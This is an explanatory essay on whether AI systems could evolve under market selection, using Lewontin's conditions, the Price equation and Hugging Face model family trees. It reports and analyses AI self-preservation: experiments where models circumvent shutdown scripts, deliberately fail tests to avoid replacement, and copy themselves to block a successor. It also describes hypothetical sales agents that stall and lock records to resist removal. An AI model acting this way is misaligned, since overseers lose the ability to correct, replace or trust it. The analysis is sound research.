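# Whether advanced AI systems could persist and replicate as selected optimisers in economic and social environments

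## What it means to call an AI system a selected optimiser

A selected optimiser is a system that acts as if it pursued its own survival or spread, because systems that acted otherwise have dropped out of use. Nobody has to give it that aim, and it does not have to think about survival. The idea comes from evolutionary biology. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that a moth with a deceptive wing pattern "doesn't have the faintest clue what it's doing"; it has the pattern because birds ate the moths with less convincing wings. Something similar could happen to AI if companies and users keep some systems, discard others, and copy or imitate the ones they keep. Researchers disagree about how strong that effect is and whether it would produce systems that resist human control or merely systems that people like.

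The word "optimiser" has a strict sense and a loose one. Strictly, an optimiser searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some objective stored inside it, as a route planner does with travel time. Loosely, people use the word for anything whose behaviour looks aimed at a result. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls that apparent aim a system's "behavioral objective", and notes that even a bottle cap has one, namely to do whatever the bottle cap in fact does. An as-if goal of this kind is useful only when it helps predict what the thing will do next, and the bottle cap's does not. Biologists also describe organisms as if they had goals, and the University of Bristol's page on *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, presents the central question as whether such talk is scientifically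 useful or mere anthropomorphism. "Selected optimiser" takes the loose sense and adds a claim about history, that filtering explains why the as-if goal fits. Such a system may or may not also be an optimiser in the strict sense.

### How people copy AI systems

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs it on enormous amounts of text or on practice tasks, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve its scores. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job, such as handling insurance claims. An agent is a model together with the instructions, memory and tools (an email account, a customer database) that let it act over many steps. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose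 weights anyone can download, run and modify.

Copying a file is easy and exact, and today people usually decide when it happens. A company loads the same weights onto more servers when demand rises. A hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and posts the result. A business that likes its sales agent sets up forty more with the same instructions. The model's only contribution is having traits that lead people to choose to run it.

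What counts as one AI system is less obvious. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler on products made up of dozens of models, each started on demand for a brief task, with no lasting unit behind them. A moth is one animal with one lifespan, but the thing that survives in AI might be a weights file, a set of instructions or a product line, and one of these can survive when another doesn't.

### Three agents that resist replacement

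Suppose a furniture wholesaler runs three AI sales agents. When management plans to replace any one of them, that agent argues, stalls, and leaves the customer records in a format that no other software can read.

The first agent, the instructed agent, resists removal because its vendor instructed it to talk clients out of cancelling. The planning agent has no such instruction. It is told to close as many deals as possible this quarter, and it works out that it will close none after it is removed. The filtered agent has neither the instruction nor the reasoning. Its vendor launched two hundred variants with small differences in prompts and fine-tuning. Each month the vendor dropped the variants that clients cancelled and made more copies of the ones they kept. A few variants happened to keep their notes in an odd format, or to be so friendly with customers that the sales staff dreaded a change,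 and clients cancelled these less often. A year later every surviving variant has habits of this kind, although no one at the vendor chose them.

The three agents look much alike from the outside, but they respond to different remedies. If the vendor deletes the instruction, the instructed agent stops resisting replacement. If management can show the planning agent that its successor will close more deals, that agent loses its reason to resist, at least if its goal is for deals to be closed, whether or not it closes them itself. Neither step changes the filtered agent, whose habits stay until someone trains them out or clients start cancelling for different reasons.

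Real cases mix these causes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has described a chatbot that tried to copy itself to another server and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined the test he was describing. The set-up included instructions to pursue the goal at all costs and an explanation of how the chatbot might copy itself. The chatbot was therefore acting as a planning agent, but also to a large extent as an instructed agent.

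### Instrumental convergence

The planning agent's reasoning is known as instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to stay in existence and gain resources. Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), using "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play when it is switched off. It will also break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources, since more computing power means more and better chess.

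The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (June 2016), using a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Russell wrote that the robot has an interest in its own existence because it has a purpose, not because that interest is innate or humans put it there. A short version of the argument, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," appears on a slide from the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017).

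A line of arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the goal comes about if the agent keeps running, *q* the chance if it does not, *V* the value of the goal to the agent and *c* the cost of resisting. If resistance is sure to work, it pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *c*.

For the coffee robot, *q* is zero because nobody else is fetching coffee, and *c* is close to zero because the robot cares about nothing else. Neither has to be true of other systems. If a sales agent has a better successor, its *q* is larger than its *p*, and resisting replacement works against its own goal.

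In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) in effect challenges *c*. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and showing that survival serves one of them does not show that it serves all of them taken together. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further premises about what agents value and how much, and that its defenders have mostly not supplied them. This seems right as far as it goes. On the other side, a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that where shutdown is a final state from which nothing more can follow, avoiding it is the better policy on average for most possible reward functions (rules for scoring outcomes). But "most possible" covers all the rules one could write down, and developers do not choose theirs at random from that list.

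A means can also become an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose user wants it to shut down. The agent has learned to collect a small reward for each step toward shutdown, so it stays on to keep taking steps.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether current models try to preserve themselves. In one, reviewed by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When researchers at Google DeepMind tested three leading models, the resistance disappeared if they either told the models exactly how to let the shutdown happen or explained that a more capable system would take over. The resistance therefore seems to come more from trying to finish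 the task under unclear instructions than from trying to avoid shutdown for its own sake.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour that confusion does not fully explain. The study ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person lets an agent decide something about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or give up its access to a system. In 26.4% of episodes the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents cited their own fate in 37% of these cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons are weak evidence, so the study also used matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion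 of their weights, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

So some current agents do treat their own removal as something to avoid. This tendency could come from reasoning on the spot, imitation of human writing, or a training process that happened to favour models that keep going. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews similar experiments and attributes the behaviour to the combination of goal, tools and situation, not to a survival instinct. That reading is reasonable, but these tests cannot settle it because they record behaviour, whereas calling a system a selected optimiser is a claim about its ancestry.

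### The argument that AI never evolved

The best-known argument against fearing AI also depends on where AI systems come from. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two came together in primates. They wrote that intelligence, like horns or claws, is a means and does not supply the end. In their view, animals have survival instincts because natural selection produced them, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection and so have no such instinct. Their intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set.

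The argument assumes that survival drives come from natural selection and that AI is not subject to it. Russell disputed the first premise. In an online exchange about the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he answered that the coffee robot needs "no built-in survival instinct" to protect itself, only the goal of fetching the coffee. The other reply is to accept the first premise and deny the second. Selection does not require DNA or even life. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, it can act on anything that meets a few abstract conditions, and the development of AI may well meet them. The two replies are independent. If every AI system had modest goals and accepted shutdown, Russell's worry would go away, but the problem illustrated by the filtered sales agent would remain.

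Boudry and Friederich think this second reply establishes less than its supporters want, since people do the selecting and can select for docility. Boudry adds a test that is useful whichever side is right, which is whether something's own propagation depends on what it does. A gene has "interests", in the biologist's sense, because its future numbers depend on its effects. In Boudry's view, a language model that misleads a user has no such interests, because its propagation does not depend on whether the deception works. That is probably true of most chatbots most of the time, but it is false of the filtered agent by construction, since clients' decisions to keep or cancel it determine how many copies the vendor runs. The disagreement is then largely about how often the propagation of real AI systems depends on their behaviour in this way.

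### From Butler to Hendrycks

The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. Butler proposed that "subservience to the use of man" does among machines what natural selection does among plants and animals. Watches, for example, might drive clocks to extinction because people find them handier. He predicted that machines would become masters, with humans in the position of the dog and the horse, and called for the machines' immediate destruction, though it is hard to tell how much of this he meant. He also wrote that the machines' reproduction would stay in human hands unless people found it in their interest to change that, a qualification that writers still argue over.

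The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s what a machine would need to reproduce. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, describes the parts: a unit that builds whatever a coded tape describes, a unit that copies the tape, and a controller that coordinates the two. A machine given a tape that describes itself builds a duplicate and passes on a copy of the tape. It uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string to copy without interpreting it. Changes in the tape pass to the offspring, so these machines could evolve as well as multiply. Von Neumann insisted that they be able to evolve, because otherwise a growing crystal would count as reproducing.

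Nils Aall Barricelli ran a similar process on a Princeton computer in 1953. Whole numbers sat in a row of squares, and each copied itself a fixed distance to the left or right. In the first version, which Barricelli worked through by hand, a different number appeared wherever two collided. The numbers adapted slightly but remained plain numbers. Barricelli then let a number copy itself only with the help of another nearby, and clusters formed that reproduced together, repaired damage and picked up parasites. After staging contests between successful clusters, Barricelli concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. A row of integers has no goals and cannot reason about shutdown, so the experiment isolates the selection process in the example of the filtered sales agent.

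In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the idea to present-day AI and argued that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

### Persisting, replicating and spreading

Writers on this subject often treat three claims as one. A system persists if it stays in operation. It replicates if another working copy of it is made. It spreads if its share of all the systems in use grows. An agent that has run untouched on one forgotten server for years has persisted but has not replicated or spread. A model that a company copies onto a thousand machines has replicated, but its share can still fall if its rivals are copied onto ten thousand in the same period. The filtered agent's chummy manner can spread without any files being copied, if a competing vendor notices that it sells and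 imitates it.

Omohundro's chess robot both tries to persist and copies itself, but these are separate predictions with separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues' 26.4% is a rate of attempts to persist, and their scheme treats self-copying only as a way to block removal. Chin reports a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, after finding messages about its coming replacement, tried to copy itself and interfere with the new system in about 2% of runs. That would be replication as a means of persisting, because if the copy worked and the company deleted the original, there would still be only one. The filtered agent has never tried to copy itself, but its vendor makes all the copies, and half the furniture wholesalers in the country may have one.

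## The conditions for natural selection and how to measure its effect

Natural selection follows from three conditions, none of which mentions life. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stated them roughly as follows:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
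3. Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. For AI, the population might be all the sales agents now in use, and an agent's offspring would be the agents that a vendor copies from it, trains from it or models on it. A variant's fitness is then the rate at which people keep, copy or imitate it, relative to its rivals.

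Lewontin stressed that natural selection requires little. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. Resources needn't be scarce either, since two strains of bacteria in a broth with food to spare still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also described selection among molecules, in test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA strands that multiply with the help of an enzyme. An ordinary strand and a mutant both doubled once a minute. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0, so the mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present.

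Hendrycks, who calls heredity "retention", argues that AI meets the conditions easily. Companies run many different agents, build new ones by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones, and copy some more than others. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because its developer reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

The conditions themselves need some correction. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness doesn't have to be heritable. If tall people have more children this generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. The trait does have to be heritable, meaning that parent and offspring are more alike than two individuals picked at random from their generations. If every vendor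 trained its next agent on the same pool of all vendors' current outputs, each new agent would resemble last year's agents in general but would be no closer to its own predecessor than to a rival's. Selection among product lines would then have no inherited differences to act on.

Godfrey-Smith adds that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait are part of the reason why some variants leave more offspring. Suppose the cheapest vendor's agents happen to exaggerate, and clients choose them for the price. Exaggeration spreads, but only because the agents that exaggerate are also the cheapest. The vendor would lose no sales by making them honest, so the spread of exaggeration does not meet the requirement.

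### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions imply that a population will change, but not how much or in which direction. George Price's formula, published in the early 1970s, splits the change in a trait's average value into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance.

The derivation starts with every system in use this year. For each system, let *z* be the measured value of some trait, and let *w* be its fitness, counted here as the number of systems in use next year that derive from it (including itself, if its owner keeps it). Let Δ*z* be the average trait value of those descendants minus the system's own. A bar or an E means an average over this year's population.

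A system with *w* descendants contributes *w* entries to next year's list, and their average trait is *z* + Δ*z*. Next year's average is therefore

E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄* = E(*wz*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Subtracting this year's average, *z̄*, gives the change. The covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is Cov(*w*, *z*) = E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*, so

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

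The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other part, the transmission term, measures how descendants differ from the systems they came from, weighted by how many descendants each system has.

The measurement period has to be the same for every individual, because how quickly a type reproduces affects how fast it grows. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, every individual has exactly two offspring, but one type takes a day to reproduce and the other takes two. Each day, the fast type doubles while the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of two.

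### Sales agents that exaggerate

In a hypothetical market of 100 sales agents, 40 exaggerate what the product can do (*z* = 1) and 60 do not (*z* = 0). Exaggeration wins business, so each exaggerator leads to an average of 1.5 deployments next year, and each honest agent to 1.0. If every copy is faithful, next year has 60 exaggerators and 60 honest agents, so the exaggerators' share rises from 40% to 50%. The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness is 1.2, and the covariance between fitness and *z* is 0.60 − 1.2 × 0.40 = 0.12. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives 0.10, an increase of ten percentage points.

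If the vendors also retrain their agents before each release, some of the exaggerators' copies become honest. At a correction rate of 30%, 18 of the 60 copies change, leaving 42 exaggerators out of 120, or 35%. The transmission term is 0.40 × 1.5 × (−0.30)/1.2 = −0.15, which outweighs the selection term. The last column of the table shows where the share ends up if the same rates apply every year.

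| Exaggerators' copies made honest | Selection term | Transmission term | Share next year | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 points | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | +10 points | −10 points | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | +10 points | −15 points | 35% | 10% |

Correcting 30% of the copies a year never eliminates the exaggerators. Their share settles at one in ten, because their advantage grows in absolute terms as they become rare, since nearly all their competitors are then honest. To eliminate them, the vendors would have to correct at least a third of the copies a year. Below that rate, an exaggerator leaves more exaggerating descendants than an honest agent leaves honest ones.

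Selection is as strong in the 20% case as in the other two, although an observer would see a stable market and might conclude that nothing was favouring exaggeration. The share would rise ten points in the first year that the vendors skipped the retraining. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar example by the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealth is strongly heritable and wealthier people have more children, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, and the population does not change.

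The reverse mistake is also possible. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated a song tradition with 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each learner picked up songs from five older singers. Songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation, and the three graphs look almost identical. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with more predictable material. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs, so selection favoured complexity, but the forgetting was strong enough to simplify the songs anyway.

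Nettle explains that biologists can usually ignore the transmission term because DNA copying is faithful and mutation has no preferred direction. Steady change in a trait is then good evidence of selection. AI is much more like the songs, because developers deliberately change their systems at every release. If sales agents become more flattering over five years, the cause could be that clients keep the agents that flatter them, or that a training method makes every model a little more flattering than the last. To separate the two, someone would need to know which agents flattered, which ones clients kept, and what developers turned each one into. The result would describe only the past, because the Price equation is an identity that holds for any population, and next year's covariance may be different.

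### Fisher's theorem and the cost of copying errors

The trait in the equation can be fitness itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses this to derive a result that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so if copying changes nothing and the transmission term is zero,

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄*.

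Because variance is never negative, average fitness rises until every remaining variant is equally fit, and it rises fastest where variants differ most in fitness. Among the sales agents, the variance is 0.06 and the average is 1.20, so with faithful copying the average rises by 0.06/1.20 = 0.05, to 1.25. Fitness here means success at getting deployed, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean progress. In this case, it rose because more agents were exaggerating.

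Once copies differ from their originals, the guarantee no longer holds. With 30% correction, average fitness falls to 1.175, as the vendors wanted. Random errors can also change which variant wins. Harris pictures fitness as height on a landscape where each point is a possible design and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. On a tall, narrow peak, most offspring land on the slopes or at the bottom. On a lower, broader hill, offspring stay near the top, so the population can grow faster in the long run than the one on the peak.

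For a peak with the shape of a bell curve, Harris gives the long-run growth factor as

λ = *f*<sub>max</sub> × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]<sup>*d*/2</sup>,

where *f*<sub>max</sub> is the fitness at the summit, *d* is the number of traits that vary, and ν is the squared ratio of the typical mutation size to the width of the peak. Take two traits, a narrow peak of height 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 1), and a broad one of height 1 that is ten times as wide as a mutation (ν = 0.01). The narrow peak's growth factor is about 0.76 and the broad peak's about 0.90, so the broad one wins with half the height. According to Harris, experiments with viruses have borne out this effect, known as survival of the flattest.

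One AI sales agent might perform very well with a finely balanced set of instructions, while another performs fairly well with almost any. If every client rewrites the instructions a little, the second agent may be more common after a few rounds, even though no client would have preferred it in a side-by-side test of the originals. However, the formula assumes that changes are equally likely in both directions, and Harris rejects that assumption for AI systems that design their successors. People who edit an agent aren't making random errors either, and if their edits mostly improve it, the first agent loses much of its disadvantage.

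### Paradigm and marginal cases

Populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, reviews the 2009 book in which Godfrey-Smith replaced the yes-or-no test with a set of scales. They measure how faithfully offspring inherit traits, how much variation there is, how strongly members compete, whether small changes in a trait make only small changes in fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics, such as limb length, rather than on accidents, such as lightning strikes. Paradigm cases are populations that can evolve new and useful structures. In marginal cases, something like selection happens but produces few such structures. For instance, if offspring differ too much from their parents, each generation loses what the previous one gained.

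The scale for character and accident is awkward to apply to AI, because products often succeed through their position. Hendrycks mentions that Internet Explorer had an advantage over other browsers because some websites required it and users could not remove it. An AI agent bundled with a company's office software would likewise spread because of the bundle, however it behaved.

Boudry and Friederich apply Godfrey-Smith's framework to AI and add considerations that are not on O'Connor's list, such as the size of the steps between generations, sharing across lineages, and foresight. Godfrey-Smith called the list incomplete, so adding to it is fair.

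The fidelity of AI copying depends on how the copy is made. DNA copying, with repair, makes at most about one error per ten billion base pairs per generation. A weights file can be copied with no errors at all, but identical copies give selection no variation to act on. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases for that reason. Variation in AI must come from people or systems that make changes, and a light fine-tune preserves far more of the original than a rival's imitation does. O'Connor's main objection to the scales applies here, because a single number for fidelity may hide the differences that matter. Godfrey-Smith replied that the scales are an aid to thinking and may support no more precision than "high" and "low".

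AI systems often change greatly between generations because a developer can replace a whole design, whereas organisms mostly change by small variations. A redesign may discard whatever made the old system popular, which weakens the link between that system's success and the new one's traits.

Boudry and Friederich also note that AI developers share improvements freely across lineages, which mixes the lineages together, and they conclude that natural selection "loses traction". This seems only partly right. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and a useful gene can then spread faster than any one strain. Nettle's singers each had five teachers, and the Price equation still applied. Sharing makes it harder for selection to favour one vendor's whole product line over another's, but it gives a single behaviour that sells, such as the filtered agent's friendliness, more ways to spread.

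Boudry and Friederich give foresight the most weight. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change before they make it, and people choose which systems to keep with purposes in mind. Godfrey-Smith accepted in 2007 that selection can act on variation that someone directs, but added that it may then explain less of the result. An AI system's abilities will therefore come mostly from its designers and its training, though selection may still explain why some of the resulting behaviours are more common than others.

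Some populations also become less Darwinian over time. O'Connor explains that in an animal's body, a cell's reproductive success comes to depend largely on external factors and much less on its own qualities, so selection among cells has little to act on. A vendor could aim for something similar by fixing the number of copies of each agent in advance, regardless of cancellations. The selection term would then be close to zero, though few vendors could ignore their customers for long.

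### Why cumulative adaptation is harder

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that people who see evolution everywhere have forgotten to ask how much of it there is. He was responding to Perry Metzger's claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky accepted that a sort of selection is common. For example, stars that explode soon after forming are missing from the night sky, so the stars people see are disproportionately long-lived. But a long-lived star does not pass its advantage to new stars, so nobody expects stars to have intricate machinery for burning longer.

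Selection works only slightly better on corporations. Incompetent ones go bankrupt, but a spin-off company takes little of its character from its parent, partly because the parent's chief executive cannot be copied. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can accumulate at most four generations' worth of change. Yudkowsky puts the error rate for DNA at about one per hundred million bases per generation, so genetic information lasts for millions of generations. A gene with a 3% advantage therefore has time to spread through the population, which takes 768 generations in the post's example, and then another gene that depends on it can arise. Complicated organs come from long chains of such steps. The complicated features of a corporation come from human designers, and bankruptcy only filters the results a little.

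Self-copying nanomachines, Yudkowsky's other example, would fail for the opposite reason. Designers could encrypt their building instructions so that changing one bit would scramble everything, and all the copies would then be identical. A machine might still pass on a helpful assembly fault, but if this cut its copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the covariance in the Price equation would be tiny. The machines would also run out of atoms after a few generations, and selection continues only if a large part of the population repeatedly dies and makes room for others.

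Yudkowsky's requirements for complex adaptation are much stricter than Lewontin's. He requires replication, substantial variation in both traits and reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, faithful long-range inheritance, frequent births, and many repetitions of this whole process.

AI clearly replicates, and it varies more than the nanomachines because people keep altering it. Selection is probably strong too, since customers can abandon a product within weeks and differences in uptake can be far larger than the 3% advantage in the biological example. With faithful copying, a trait with the invented exaggerators' 50% advantage would spread from 1% to 99% of agents in 23 rounds of selection, while a trait with a 3% advantage would take 311 rounds. If vendors select once a month, the first would take about two years and the second about 26.

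The other requirements are more doubtful. A lasting correlation requires stable tastes, and clients who like friendly agents this year may tire of them next year. Long-range inheritance requires habits to survive dozens of updates, including occasional complete redesigns. The number of generations is also small for now. At one round a month, Yudkowsky's 768 generations would take 64 years. Hendrycks expects millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime, which would be enough, but that forecast is about systems that produce new versions without waiting for contract renewals.

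So AI today falls well short of the conditions under which selection alone could build something as intricate as an eye. But it may not need to meet them for selection to do serious damage. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post objected that one step of selection can be enough. For example, if nanomachines had a separate circuit that stopped them from copying themselves, a single mutation that broke the circuit would produce a machine whose descendants multiply without limit, without any new machinery.

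This objection is stronger for AI than for nanomachines because training already supplies the complicated parts, such as fluent persuasion and the ability to plan, and selection only has to influence how systems use them. The vendor in the earlier example launched two hundred variants of its sales agent. Eight yes-or-no decisions are more than enough to pick one of them. That is far too little information to specify a skill, but plenty to choose the variant that makes clients reluctant to leave. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to doubt that markets will produce an elaborate survival instinct from nothing, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will favour simple habits some systems already have.

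### Selection without reproduction

Some filtering involves no copying. Suppose a company buys forty different agents and drops the thirty that are easiest to cancel. The average remaining agent is harder to cancel than the average of the original forty, so the Price equation has a nonzero selection term, with *w* equal to 1 for the survivors and 0 for the rest. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and concludes that it is part of natural selection but not enough by itself, though he admits that the boundary is fuzzy. Culling cannot produce an agent that is harder to cancel than the hardest of the original forty.

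Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) go further in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, arguing that a population can evolve even if none of its members ever has offspring. They replace heredity with memory, their term for any process that keeps the mix of types in a population fairly stable over time. Memory can come from offspring resembling their parents, or from an environment that keeps producing the same types because earlier members altered it.

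Their simulations contain two types of unit, A and B, that the environment produces at random. Occasional extinctions wipe out every unit. The environment initially produces B's at twice the rate of A's, but each A changes its surroundings in a way that makes further A's more likely, and this change outlasts the extinctions. When only A's could do this and resources were unlimited, they made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B's could also alter the environment, but half as effectively, B's led at first. If resources were also limited, A's needed more than a dozen extinctions to reach a share similar to the one they had gained quickly when only they could alter the environment.

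Papale and colleagues then had each B last 20 time steps and each A only 10, with equal production rates. If neither type altered the environment, B's dominated. If only A's altered it, A's took over despite their shorter lives. If both altered it and A's were twice as effective, the two types ended up in similar numbers, and A's won once the researchers doubled their effect again. In a final version with a hundred linked compartments, A's started in one and had spread to nearly all of them after 35 extinctions.

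The researchers had the origin of life in mind. Their model leaves out mutation, so it shows existing types changing in frequency but not new ones arising. It proves that the process is possible without claiming how common it is. It is not very surprising that A's do well, since the program makes their effects on the environment add up and never fade. The contest with durability is useful because it separates two ways a type can last. Its members can survive for a long time, or they can leave behind conditions that bring the type back.

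An AI agent could do the latter without any surviving copies. Suppose the furniture wholesaler deletes its sales agent and the vendor goes out of business, so that all the other copies are lost too. The customer records are still in the agent's odd format, the staff have built their routines around its habits, and customers expect its chatty emails. The next supplier will have to fit its agent to all of this, and may well produce something very like the old one without having seen it. How long the effect lasts depends on how long these traces remain, and converting the records over a weekend would remove a good part of it.

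## What AI systems pass on when they are copied, retrained or imitated

Applying the Price equation to AI requires listing which systems descend from which, and that depends on what we count as reproduction. Suppose the vendor of the filtered sales agent moves it to a newer model but keeps its instructions and its notes on clients. The old agent has one offspring that closely resembles it if we trace descent through instructions and notes, but none if we trace it through weights.

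A lineage is a chain of systems, each copied from, trained from or designed by an earlier one. At least seven things could form a lineage. In the table, a merge is a model made by combining the weights of several others, and agent code is the program that runs a model and connects it to its tools.

| What might evolve | How people copy it | How faithfully | What makes it vary | How its traits affect its spread |
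|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Duplicating a file | Exactly | Further training | People download and run models that work well for them |
| Fine-tuned versions and merges | Training a parent further, or combining several | Closely, if the change is light | New data, choice of parents | Developers build on versions they like |
| Prompts and memories | Duplicating text | Exactly as text, loosely as behaviour | Edits by people or by the agent | People reuse prompts that work, and useful memories make an agent costly to replace |
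| Agent code | Duplicating a program or borrowing parts | Exactly, until someone edits it | Programmers and coding agents | Developers reuse code that works |
| Training data | Duplicating a dataset, or having a model write more | Exactly as a file, loosely in its effects | Filtering, additions, new sources | Developers keep data that produced good models |
| A recognisable character | Imitation, or training on a model's outputs | Loosely | Every retraining | Users ask for characters they like |
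| The firm | Spin-offs, or rivals adopting its methods | Poorly | Staff and strategy | Success makes it bigger but seldom gives it offspring |

A file can be passed on unchanged and still produce different behaviour in a new model. For example, an instruction to keep clients talking may make one model charming and its replacement tiresome. Behaviour can also be passed on without the files, as happens when a developer trains a model to sound much like a rival's without ever having seen the rival's files.

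Notes and memories let an agent pass on what it learned on the job. A vendor can copy one agent's notes into forty new agents in an afternoon, whereas the offspring of a moth that learned to avoid a lamp must learn to avoid it themselves. In an abstract that appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry use the term evolvable AI for systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. A release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on their article mentions the inheritance of acquired traits as one way such systems would differ from organisms.

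### Family trees of open models

The best measurements of inheritance come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models and can record which earlier model each one came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants across five generations, but only two of its eighteen children had children of their own. Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

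The study measured resemblance by comparing the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. Related models had much more in common than models picked at random. That meets Godfrey-Smith's test for a heritable trait, at least for traits that developers write down.

The pattern within families was less like biology. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which means the siblings had changed in the same direction. Random changes would have produced the opposite pattern. If each fine-tune changed 15% of its parent's traits at random, a child would match its parent on 85% of them, but two siblings would match on only about 72% (0.85 × 0.85), because a trait would have to stay unchanged in both.

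Licences changed in 15% of some 320,000 pairs of parent and child models, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive. Some of the changes violated the terms of the original licence. The model's task changed in 23% of pairs, also mostly in one direction. Languages shifted towards English, and the child models' documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

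Laufer and colleagues suggest that environmental pressures, from the market or from developers' habits, explain these trends. That may be so, but the changes happen between parent and child, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Licences would become more permissive even if every model had the same number of offspring, much as the songs in Nettle's simulation became simpler when singers forgot the details. A test for selection would also have to check whether models with permissive licences leave more descendants.

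The labels also describe the models imperfectly. About 30% of derivative models have documentation that mentions automatic generation, and two siblings made with the same software may have similar documentation even if their weights differ. The trees also miss some relationships. Two sizes of Qwen1.5 count as unrelated because neither is a fine-tune of the other, although Alibaba released both under the same name.

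### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can transmit traits that nobody intended to copy, even through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it only to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same underlying model, the student, on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

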